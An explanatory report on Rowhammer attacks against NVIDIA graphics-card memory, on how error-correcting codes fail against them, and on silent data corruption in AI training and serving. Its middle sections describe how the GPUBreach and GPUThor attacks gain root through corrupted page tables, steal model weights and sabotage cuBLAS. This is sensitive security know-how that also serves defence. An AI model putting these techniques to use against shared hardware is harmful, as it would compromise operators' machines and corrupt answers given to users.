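In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tried to produce more bit flips than GPUHammer's eight. According to GPUThor's comparison, they found an average of 94.8 flips per bank on an A6000, against 2 for GPUHammer. They also read and wrote both the card's memory and the host's. Andrew Kwong, a co-author, described the result as "complete compromise of the machine", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

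**GeForge**, developed by a different team, targets the page directory, an index that points to the page tables. Tom's Hardware, in *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

Both attacks needed the IOMMU, which limits what the card can reach, to be off. Without those limits, an attacker who controls the card's page tables can also reach the host's memory, including the kernel. Schneier on Security describes the IOMMU as disabled by default in BIOS settings, which control how a computer starts up, and GPUThor reports that it is often off on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

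*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took over the host with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU still has to let the card write to some parts of host memory, because the GPU's driver exchanges messages with the card there. The driver runs inside the kernel and trusted those messages. The researchers corrupted them from the card, which caused the driver to write where it shouldn't. This gave an ordinary user's program root access, meaning full administrative control of the computer.

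Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use. These checks would protect the host, but an attacker who controlled the page tables would still control the GPU.

The researchers also demonstrated attacks that stayed within the graphics card. They copied secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library while another program was using it, and they read a language model's weights. Then they changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that many AI programs use to multiply matrices. This change reduced the accuracy of image models from as high as 80% to 0%.

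The cuBLAS attack left the weights unchanged, so an operator who compared every weight in GPU memory with the original would find no error, even though the model gave wrong answers to everything. Verifying a running model therefore requires checking both the weights and the code that uses them.

The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 reward. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

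### Which hardware has shown flips

The number of bit flips researchers could produce on an A6000 rose quickly. GPUHammer averaged 2 per bank, GeForge 2.2, GPUBreach 5.6 and GDDRHammer 94.8. In September 2026, Lin and colleagues reported 14,311 per bank in GPUThor, and more on an A5000. Across four card models, they found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, which approaches the worst results for DDR4. GPUThor also produced errors that ECC could not correct.

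The table below brings together the published results for graphics cards and for HBM chips on laboratory boards.

| Memory | Hardware | Flips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A6000 | Found | GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach and GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | Found | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060 | Found | GeForge, as reported by Tom's Hardware |
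| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 (laptop) | None found | GPUHammer and GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | None found | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None found | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
| GDDR7 | RTX 50 series | None reported | HotHardware |
| HBM2 | A30 | None found | Lin and colleagues, GPUThor |
| HBM2 | Six chips on laboratory boards | Found in all six | Olgun and colleagues |
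| HBM2e | A100 | None found | Lin and colleagues, GPUHammer |

The GDDR7 entry rests on weaker evidence than the others. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* says cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 "seem to be safe", but doesn't describe the tests. It also names the A6000 and the RTX 3060 as the only cards known to be vulnerable, which is out of date because GPUThor has since shown that others are too.

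The most likely reason the results differ between cards is that their memory chips differ. Lin and colleagues point out that the laptop RTX 3080 uses different GDDR6 chips from the A6000, possibly with a higher threshold. The type of memory doesn't fully explain the results, since some GDDR6 cards had bit flips and others didn't. The processor generation doesn't either, since the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 had no flips but belong to the same processor family as the four cards on which GPUThor found them.

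All the cards with confirmed flips are workstation or consumer cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which first appeared in 2020. People run AI models on these cards, and cloud services rent them out. But the largest AI models run on data-centre accelerators with HBM, where neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor found any flips.

### Why "none found" does not mean immune

The A6000 results are the best reason for caution about treating a low flip count as evidence of resistant memory. GPUHammer found two flips per bank after 30 hours of testing, which suggested that the card's memory was very resistant. GPUThor used improved methods and found some 7,000 times as many flips on the same model of card, so the earlier count had mostly reflected the limits of the attack.

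There is also direct evidence that HBM cells can flip. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six HBM2 chips on laboratory boards that let them control every command sent to the memory. Bits flipped in every row they tested. In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped (about 3%), which the researchers considered enough for a practical attack on a real system.

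A bit in the weakest row flipped after each adjacent row had been activated 14,531 times. This took 1.3 milliseconds, while the memory normally refreshes every row once every 32 milliseconds. Vulnerability varied between chips and between layers within a chip. In one chip, the most vulnerable part had about twice the error rate of the least vulnerable part.

Olgun and colleagues studied a related effect called RowPress, in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time instead of opening and closing repeatedly. When they kept rows open for as long as the HBM2 standard allows, the number of times a row had to be opened to cause a flip fell by a factor of more than 200 on average. When they kept a row open for far longer than the standard allows, opening it once was enough. A chip's Rowhammer threshold therefore depends on how its rows are used and can't be treated as a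 fixed safety margin.

These experiments show that HBM2 cells are vulnerable to disturbance, but don't amount to an attack on a GPU. For the main measurements, the researchers turned off refresh, ECC and the built-in defences. A program running on a GPU can't turn these off or send its own commands to the memory.

The researchers studied the defences separately. One chip had a form of target row refresh that the HBM2 standard doesn't mention. By observing when the chip refreshed extra rows, they worked out how it chose them and found a way to flip bits despite it. They did this on a laboratory board. GPUThor tried its attack on an A30, a graphics card that uses HBM2, and found no flips.

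Some flips may also go undetected because newer memory, including the HBM2e in the A100, the HBM3 in later data-centre accelerators and the GDDR7 in the RTX 5090, has ECC inside the memory chips. It corrects a single wrong bit before the data leave the chip, so a test that looks for wrong values from outside would miss the flip. This correction protects the data, but it also hides how close the memory is to failing.

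The tests that found no bit flips also covered little memory. GPUHammer tested four banks of one A100. GPUThor tested one gigabyte on each card where it found no flips, although an RTX 4090 has 24. Weak cells vary so much between chips that finding no flips in one gigabyte of one card is little evidence about another card of the same model.

Some of these cards may be resistant to Rowhammer. GPUThor's attack worked well enough on four models that its complete failure on an RTX 4090 probably reflects a real difference, and refresh management in GDDR6X is a plausible cause. But GPUThor designed its attack around the target row refresh in Ampere cards with GDDR6. It leaves open whether the other cards have better defences, memory cells less prone to bit flips, or just different defences that need a different attack.

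According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations of its GPUs, and the last two include its HBM accelerators for data centres.

### What an attacker needs

For all of these attacks, the attacker must be able to run ordinary programs on the graphics card. GPUBreach and GPUThor assume an attacker with no special privileges, although HotHardware says that the attacks require full system access. The attacker could be a customer who rents time on the card, a colleague who shares the workstation, or someone who wrote a malicious program that the machine's owner installs.

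To damage another customer's model with GPUHammer, an attacker also needs the two customers' data to share a memory bank, and must be able to influence where the victim's weights are stored. Lin and colleagues relied on a popular memory-management library that made this placement predictable. The attack fails if the hardware gives each customer separate memory channels.

The page-table attacks corrupt the address translations for the attacker's own program, so they don't need a second customer. On a single-user workstation, a program without administrator rights can use GPUBreach to gain them. The attack also applies to cards shared between containers, which separate customers in software but run on the same kernel. There, root access to the host would expose every customer on the machine. Lin and colleagues did not examine virtual GPUs or cards with hardware partitions.

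An attacker also has to search each new card for weak cells. This was a serious obstacle when the rate was two flips per bank, and an attacker whose next session ran on a different card would have had to start over. The search is easier at GPUThor's rates because weak cells are plentiful.

GPUHammer and GPUBreach also require ECC to be off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud services that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

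## Error-correcting memory and where it fails

Until August 2026, switching on ECC stopped every published Rowhammer attack on a graphics card. The most common kind of ECC, SECDED, uses extra stored bits to correct one wrong bit in a block of data and detect two. When three bits flip in the same block, SECDED may change a fourth and return the wrong data as if it were correct.

### How SECDED works

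The extended Hamming (8,4) code is small enough to follow by hand. It stores four bits of data in a block of eight. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 hold check bits, which the memory system sets so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

| Group | Positions |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Whole block | 1 to 8 |

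For the data 0000, every group has an even number of 1s if the check bits are all 0, so the system stores 00000000. When a program reads the block, a circuit called the decoder counts the 1s in each group again.

Suppose only the bit at position 5 has flipped, so the block reads 00001000. Groups A and C now each contain an odd number of 1s, and so does the whole block. Group A counts for 1, B for 2 and C for 4. Adding the values of the odd groups gives the position of the error, 1 + 4 = 5, and the decoder flips that bit back.

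Suppose two bits flip, at positions 1 and 2, so the block reads 11000000. Groups A and B are odd, which would indicate an error at position 3 if only one bit had flipped. But a single flip would have left the whole block with an odd number of 1s, and it has two. The decoder therefore detects a double error. It reports the error as uncorrectable because flips at positions 5 and 6 would produce the same parities.

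**Three flips.** If the first three bits flip, the block reads 11100000. Groups A and B each contain two 1s and group C contains none, so all three look correct, but the whole block has an odd number of 1s. The only single flip that would explain this is at position 8, so the decoder "repairs" the block to 11100001. That is the valid encoding of 1000, so the program receives 1000 instead of 0000. The decoder raises no alarm and at most counts the change as a successful repair.

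This happens because any two valid blocks differ in at least four positions. A block with one flipped bit is one flip from the original and at least three from any other valid block, so the nearest valid block is the original. A block with three flipped bits can be one flip from a wrong valid block, and in this small code it always is. Four flips can turn one valid block into another, and then every check passes.

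Real memory uses longer blocks, which need fewer check bits in proportion to the data. In these blocks, some combinations of three flipped bits point to a position that doesn't exist, and the decoder can report those. Other combinations still cause a false repair.

A correction also doesn't necessarily fix the stored data. AMD's *Error Correction Code* (2023) describes SECDED for HBM in one of the company's programmable chips. The controller corrects a wrong bit as it reads the data, without losing speed. It writes the corrected value back only if the customer chooses that setting, which makes the memory less efficient. Without the write-back, the wrong bit stays in memory, and if a second bit flipped in the same block, the code could no longer correct the block. Model weights are particularly exposed to this build-up because a service may keep the same copy in memory for weeks.

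### ECC in the memory chip and in the system

The error correction built into newer memory chips is called on-die ECC. It is always on in GDDR7 and HBM3, according to Mezha's *NVIDIA warns that its professional graphics cards may be vulnerable*.

System-level ECC works outside the memory chip. The graphics processor's memory controller calculates check bits when it writes data and tests them when it reads the data back, so it can also catch errors that occur between the memory and the processor. It can report the errors it finds to the driver. Owners of workstation cards can usually turn system-level ECC on or off.

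| Hardware | On-die ECC | System-level ECC |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 to A6000 (GDDR6) | No | Yes, but the owner can switch it off |
| A100 (HBM2e) | Yes | Yes |
| H100 (HBM3) | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell workstation cards (GDDR7) | Yes | Yes |

System-level ECC isn't available on every GPU, as Tom's Hardware points out, so owners of some consumer cards can't follow advice to enable it.

How much ECC reduces usable memory and speed depends on where the check bits are stored. Graphics cards with GDDR usually set aside part of their ordinary memory for check bits, while HBM has dedicated storage for them, according to a reply in *GPU Memory Less Than Promised*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows AI models by up to 10%, according to the GPUHammer researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). That is 3 GB of memory, enough for about 1.6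 billion 16-bit weights.

Ordinary processors can also lose memory capacity to error correction. Lockwood says NVIDIA's Grace processor has 512 GiB of low-power memory, but customers can use only 480 GiB, again a loss of one sixteenth, because the check bits share the space with the data.

Owners don't always know whether ECC is on. In *Different VRAM Capacity on Two RTX A6000 GPUs (PNY vs. NVIDIA)*, a forum user asked why one A6000 showed 49,140 MiB and another only 46,068, and suspected different firmware. The cause was the ECC setting, and the thread's solution was to disable ECC. That recovered 3 GiB but removed the card's main protection against Rowhammer.

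### NVIDIA's advice of July 2025

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA issued a notice recommending system-level ECC for workstation and data-centre cards of every generation from Volta (2017) to Blackwell, and for the Jetson line of small computers, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. NVIDIA based the notice on the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem".

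The advice was sound for GPUHammer, which found eight isolated flips in four memory banks, because a decoder that repairs one wrong bit per block can correct all of them. But GPUHammer did not show what would happen if an attack produced many more flips.

Like system-level ECC, on-die ECC can correct only a limited number of bit flips. The Hacker News therefore overstated its protection when it reported in 2025 that newer products such as the H100 and RTX 5090 were unaffected because they have on-die ECC.

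### GPUThor

The University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer reported in August 2026 that a much stronger attack, GPUThor, could overwhelm system-level ECC. They had told NVIDIA about it on 29 April, according to CyberInsider (2026), and had also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes the tests that produced the 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. The researchers attacked four memory banks on each of the four workstation cards, for 24 hours per bank. The A5000 had the most flips per gigabyte, about 500 times the 758 produced by GDDRHammer, the strongest earlier attack.

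The researchers then looked for 16-byte blocks in which more than one bit had flipped. They found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 blocks with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of the blocks with three.

These numbers are roughly what chance would produce. A gigabyte contains about 67 million 16-byte blocks. If flips land at random, with an average of λ per block, the share of blocks with exactly k flips is approximately

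λ^k / k!

when λ is small. At the A5000's rate, λ is about 0.0056, or one flip for every 178 blocks. The formula gives some 1,060 blocks per gigabyte with two flips and two blocks with three. On an A6000, four banks hold half a gigabyte. If the same is true of the A5000, the researchers should have found about 530 doubles and one triple, compared with the 306 and two they did find. Weak cells aren't spread perfectly at random, so an exact match would be surprising.

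The same formula helps explain why ECC stopped the earlier attacks. At GDDRHammer's rate, about one block in 230 gigabytes would have two flips. Ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many blocks with two flips and a thousand times as many with three. The same ECC can therefore look completely effective against one attack and fail against a stronger one.

### Attacks with ECC switched on

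The researchers also tested an A6000 with ECC on. Hammering one bank for a day produced 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one silent data corruption, in which three bit flips caused ECC to make a wrong correction.

Each uncorrectable error stopped every program on the A6000 until someone reset the card. These errors occurred about once every two hours, so an attacker who could run programs on a shared card could repeatedly interrupt everyone else's work.

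The card also began to treat its own memory as defective. Each bank has spare rows, and after an uncorrectable error the card replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Error Management* (2023) gives a limit of eight such replacements per bank. When a card needs a ninth, it sets a flag that can qualify it for return to the manufacturer. Eleven errors in one bank would be enough to reach that limit, which fits the report in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* that the card signaled within a day that it needed replacement.

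According to The Hacker News, the researchers also gained root access to the host computer, reusing code from GPUBreach, their earlier attack on page tables. CyberInsider and The Next Web report that ECC was on at the time. A wrong address translation can survive ECC if the error is silently "repaired" to the wrong value. It can also survive because the card doesn't stop the instant it detects a double error, so a program can briefly use the corrupted data.

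*GPUThor* (2026), an article by the security company Kaspersky, is more sceptical. It calls the attack only partially effective and says the researchers claimed, but did not demonstrate, that they could run code of their choice with ECC on. The other accounts are more specific and agree with one another, so the takeover probably worked on the A6000. Kaspersky is right that nobody has shown it on newer accelerators.

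More bit flips also make attacks faster. The Next Web reports that a takeover took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's methods and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor. That comparison must be for cards with ECC off, since GPUHammer's methods don't work with it on.

### NVIDIA's updated guidance

NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the researchers published their paper. OSG (2026), which pools computing power from research institutions, summarised it for the people who run its machines. NVIDIA still recommends system-level ECC but says that operators should not treat it as a complete defence. It advises them to:

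- turn on the IOMMU and verify that it is limiting what the card can reach in host memory
- use data-centre products where they need higher assurance
- watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and row replacements
- review which customers share a GPU and how well the system separates them.

A driver update alone won't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware. OSG told its members to start with shared machines, machines with GDDR6 cards, and machines where users can run any program.

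NVIDIA says the remaining risk varies with the memory chip, the platform and the settings. It also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block the demonstrated takeover of the host or substantially limit it. The IOMMU may only limit such attacks, since GPUBreach took over a host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also does not protect weights on the card from an attacker who controls the card's page tables.

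Some evidence supports the recommendation of data-centre products. As NVIDIA points out, GPUThor's methods produced no flips in HBM2e. But the GPUThor paper reportedly argues that the takeover could still work on an A100, which uses the same class of error correction as the workstation cards. That would require a way to flip enough bits in an A100, and nobody has published one so far.

### What ECC still achieves

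GPUThor caused an average of 14,311 bit flips per bank on an A6000 with ECC off. Hammering one bank for a day with ECC on caused one silent corruption. Because that test covered a single bank on a single card, the true rate with ECC on could easily be several times higher or lower, but ECC clearly removed nearly all silent errors.

Error correction also makes attacks on chosen weights much harder. To change a particular bit without detection, an attacker would need that bit and at least two others in the same 16-byte block to flip together, or would need the error correction to flip it in a mistaken repair. Each block holds only eight 16-bit weights. Even on the A5000, the researchers found only two blocks with three flips after four days of hammering. The one-bit attacks on language models rely on flipping one of a few dozen critical bits, and the chance that any of these lies in a block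 with three flips is very small.

The attacker gets a denial of service instead. A crash every two hours is a serious nuisance for a chatbot's operator, but it is usually better than giving customers wrong answers for a week. The service can reload its weights from the file after each crash, and the operator has a reason to investigate.

Data-centre accelerators also limit the damage from a crash. NVIDIA says that an uncorrectable error on the A100 or H100 normally ends only the program that encountered it. The driver marks the affected part of memory as unusable, and other programs keep running without a reset. In rare cases the error isn't contained and may affect everything running on the card. NVIDIA's *Overview*, a newer version of the same documentation, extends the list of recovery features to Blackwell and adds one for repairing memory. According to The Next Web, the researchers think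 Blackwell's repair feature would slow GPUThor but not stop it.

ECC also cannot detect a malicious change made through an ordinary write, regardless of how many bits change. ECC checks whether stored data match their check bits, and the memory controller calculates new check bits for every write. If an attacker gains control of the page tables and overwrites a weight with an ordinary instruction, the new value passes the check, and ECC then protects that value against later bit flips.

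### Watching the error counters

An attack on a card with ECC produces many corrected errors for each uncorrectable one. The A5000 probably had around 600 single flips for every block with two flips. An operator who monitors corrected errors may therefore get a warning before the first crash, and GPUThor recommends treating a sudden rise as an attack in progress.

Memory also produces errors without an attacker, so the operator needs to know the normal error rate. In the Huawei study of HBM2 accelerators, devices averaged about 35 errors per month. Thousands of errors in a day on one card would clearly stand out against that rate, although the normal rate for GDDR6 may be different.

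The driver writes uncorrectable errors to the system log with a numbered code. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* lists code 48 for any uncorrectable ECC error and other codes that show whether the error arose in DRAM or in the SRAM on the processor chip. Another code marks errors that the card has contained. The card also keeps a permanent record of replaced rows and counts the banks running out of spare rows. Administrators can read these records from the operating system or through a separate management connection, which remains useful if the operating system has crashed or an attacker controls it.

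Large operators automate these checks. Meta's *row_remap*, part of a published set of tests for GPU clusters, looks for row replacements that are pending or have failed. Its documentation describes these as signs of memory defects that call for a reset or a new card.

Treating memory errors as a sign of worn hardware is sensible for ordinary faults, but it could lead an operator to misread an attack. GPUThor makes healthy memory look worn out, and a technician who replaces the card may not check what was running on it. The attacker would then start the next session on the replacement. Worn memory should keep failing whoever uses the card, while errors caused by an attack should stop when the attacker's program stops and reappear wherever it runs next. To see this pattern, the operator has to record which customer was using each card alongside its error counts.

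Error counts can also miss or misclassify errors. Repairs inside the memory chip may not appear in the system-level count, and a block isn't checked unless it is read. A false repair of three flips may be counted, but it can't be distinguished from a successful repair of one.

### Stronger defences

GPUThor says a complete solution requires new hardware, with either error-correcting codes that handle more wrong bits or better prevention of bit flips.

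A code that corrects two wrong bits and detects three needs valid blocks that differ in at least six positions, where SECDED needs four. It would have corrected all 387 of GPUThor's double-bit errors and reported both triple-bit errors. A silent error would require at least four flips in a block. At the A5000's flip rate, the formula above predicts one block with that many flips in about 350 gigabytes, compared with two blocks with three flips in every gigabyte. The stronger code needs more check bits and a slower decoder, and a future attack with a higher flip rate would reduce its benefit.

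**Codes that survive a failed chip**, often called Chipkill, treat all the bits of a block stored on one chip as a single unit. The decoder can rebuild that unit from the others, however many of its bits are wrong. This works well in servers, where each block is spread over many chips. It helps against Rowhammer when all the flips in a block are in the same chip, but flips in two chips may exceed what the code can correct. Chipkill is harder to use on a graphics card, where a single chip often stores the whole block, leaving no other chips to rebuild the data from. Lockwood notes that the simpler scheme in NVIDIA's Grace offers no protection if a whole row of memory fails.

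**Refresh management** is meant to prevent bit flips. The memory controller counts row activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit set by the chip's manufacturer, the controller pauses to give the chip time to refresh the rows most at risk. The chip still has to identify those rows, so if it fails to track the rows an attacker is activating, it could refresh the wrong ones.

**Per-row activation counting** removes that uncertainty by storing a count of each row's activations in the row itself. When a count reaches a limit, the chip signals the controller to wait, then refreshes the neighbouring rows. The counts require extra cells, and updating them makes each activation slightly longer.

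The limit also has to be low enough to protect the weakest cell. RowPress makes such a limit hard to set, because a counter that records how often a row opens, but not for how long, could miss a row that causes damage by staying open.

Memory standards have added defences sooner than products have. JEDEC, the industry body that sets these standards, added per-row counting to DDR5 in 2024 and included a form of refresh management in HBM4 in 2025. But a feature in a standard may be optional, and it works only if both the memory and the processor support it. Some GDDR6X cards already use refresh management, but The Next Web describes the full set of defences for graphics memory as a matter for future products. Existing GDDR6 cards therefore have to rely on ECC, the IOMMU and restrictions on who can run programs.

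Tests of DDR5 host memory show that a newer generation is not necessarily safe. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich flipped bits in one of ten DDR5 modules with an attack called ZenHammer. The following year, a team from ETH Zurich and Google used a better attack, Phoenix, to flip bits in all 15 modules they tested from SK Hynix, one of the largest memory manufacturers. DDR5's on-die ECC did not prevent the flips.

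## Faulty chips and silent data corruption

ECC protects numbers while they are in memory, but a processor can still get a calculation wrong. The wrong result then goes into memory with matching check bits, so nothing reports a problem. This is one form of silent data corruption, which also includes stored values changing without triggering any check. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in a thousand chips in Google's data centres can silently corrupt data.

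### How wrong values arise without an attacker

Fast particles, many of them produced by cosmic rays, leave a trail of electric charge when they pass through silicon. The charge can flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation in progress. It usually does no lasting damage, so repeating the calculation will probably give the correct result.

Tiny defects can make the rate at which a DRAM cell leaks charge jump up and down at random. Such a cell may hold its charge long enough to pass the factory's tests and then lose it too quickly a month later. Memory makers added on-die ECC partly because they could not find all of these weak cells in advance.

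Manufacturing defects can also cause errors in a processor's arithmetic circuits, sometimes only at certain temperatures or voltages, or for certain inputs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU at ByteDance. The GPU was nearly always right, but where the correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, it occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the researchers scaled the inputs up or down, the errors appeared only within certain ranges.

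Chip makers test every processor, but testing each one for more than a few minutes is often too expensive. Mitra and colleagues say the industry expects at most 100 to 500 defective chips per million to pass these tests. Google found about 5,000 defective chips per million over the chips' lifetimes, and about 1,000 of those could corrupt data silently.

Chips that work when new can also develop faults later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, traced the history of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults appeared during testing before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared about a year after they entered service. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues gave more weight to defects that were present from the start and grew worse, because their chips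 failed long before normal wear should have set in. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the chip, but under either one, testing chips only when they are new would miss some faults.

### Why ECC misses a wrong multiplication

Suppose a processor reads 6 and 7 from memory, and both pass their ECC checks. A defective circuit multiplies them and returns 40. The memory controller stores 40 with matching check bits, as it does for any number it writes, so every later ECC check passes.

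A chip could catch the error by doing every calculation on two sets of circuits and comparing the results. According to Mitra and colleagues, that more than doubles the area and energy of the circuits it protects, so ordinary chips don't do it.

Zheng and colleagues compared defective and healthy GPUs running the same work. ECC error counts did not correlate with wrong results, and the defective GPUs' clock speeds, temperature limits and self-reported status looked normal.

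Those researchers attribute ByteDance's silent corruption to computation and say ECC-protected memory was not a source. But Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that one of the eight faulty machines they examined in detail had flipped a single bit of a number stored in HBM, and ECC had not reported it. SECDED should correct a single wrong bit, so Lei and colleagues suspect the error correction itself had failed.

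### Evidence from large fleets

Meta and Google drew attention to silent data corruption in 2021. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that sometimes calculated a file's size as zero when the file was not empty. Software unpacking a database then skipped the file, and the data went missing. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few unreliable processor cores per several thousand machines at Google.

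More recent estimates are higher, partly because companies have become better at finding faulty chips. Mitra and colleagues counted between 318 and 1,857 silently corrupting chips per million across 11 of Google's computing platforms. Meta (2025) gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, which is within that range, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by particles. It doesn't specify a time period for either rate.

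A defective chip may seem reliable for weeks. Checks of real training work on known faulty AI accelerators at Google found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days.

Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and hardware caused 78% of the unexpected ones. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed only six of the unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption.

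*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) says that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours in Meta's run. That figure seems to come from dividing the run's 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Counting only unexpected hardware failures gives one about every four hours.

The six interruptions probably undercount the silent errors, since an error that doesn't stop the job can easily go unrecorded. Lei and colleagues built Aegis, a system that looks for such errors continuously. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

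At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google estimated one every week or two for training its Gemini models.

### Effects on training

During training, a program repeatedly measures the model's error, called the loss, and calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce it. These adjustments are called gradients. Large runs split the work across thousands of chips and combine their gradients after each step, so a wrong number from one chip can alter the weights on all of them.

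Most of these errors do little harm. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption, and trained the same models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The errors changed the gradients by at most 5.1%. The weights drifted from those on the healthy machine, but the loss stayed almost identical.

The researchers also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, the resulting model was about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. The two gave different answers to some questions, but no more often than if the training examples had come in a different order. The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of one run, and the resulting model scored 0% on a reading test, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model. Similar jumps occurred earlier in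 the runs on two other machines, and those models recovered.

The training loss is a poor way to detect even errors that do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the calculations of two small models during training. The most lasting damage came from errors in the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the words before it, yet these errors barely changed the loss when they happened. Errors in most other calculations made the loss jump, but later training largely undid their effects.

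Engineers who notice corruption in time can go back to a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Meta warns that subtle errors in gradients can take weeks or months to show, and by then many of the checkpoints may contain them too. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious changes to the weights and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

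Unlike a later error, an error during training becomes part of the model before the developer tests it, so the tests measure the model that users will get.

### Effects on answers to users

In a deployed model, a one-time calculation error may corrupt one answer, while a wrong stored weight can affect every answer until someone reloads the model. A defective arithmetic circuit can affect any answer its machine produces, and reloading the model doesn't help because the weights were already correct.

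Large models are more exposed to faulty chips because each copy runs on many chips. Without screening, if one chip in a thousand is defective and each copy uses 32 chips, about 3% of copies will include at least one defective chip. The other copies will work normally, so users may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

Meta says such faults can affect thousands of users and bypass rules on privacy or integrity, but it doesn't report how often this happens. NVIDIA's *Silent errors in large scale LLM training* describes the effect on large-scale training and inference (running a model to answer users) as "poorly understood". The detailed counts from Llama 3 and ByteDance are for training, where engineers can repeat a step and compare the results, while a chatbot's user rarely has a correct answer to compare with.

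### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

A model can start giving worse answers for reasons other than faulty hardware. In August and September 2025, three overlapping errors in Anthropic's infrastructure affected its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes them to software and settings and doesn't report a faulty chip.

| Cause | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
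| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious mistakes in code | 2 September |
| Bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip | 25 or 26 August | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

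The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

Anthropic had noticed a related problem in December 2024 and written code to work around it. The following August, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper compiler bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on what the chip had calculated just before and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

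Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first error began.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three errors also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

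These symptoms closely resemble those of hardware faults. In simulations by Wen and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, flipped bits also made models switch to another language. Intermittent failures are also typical of a defective GPU.

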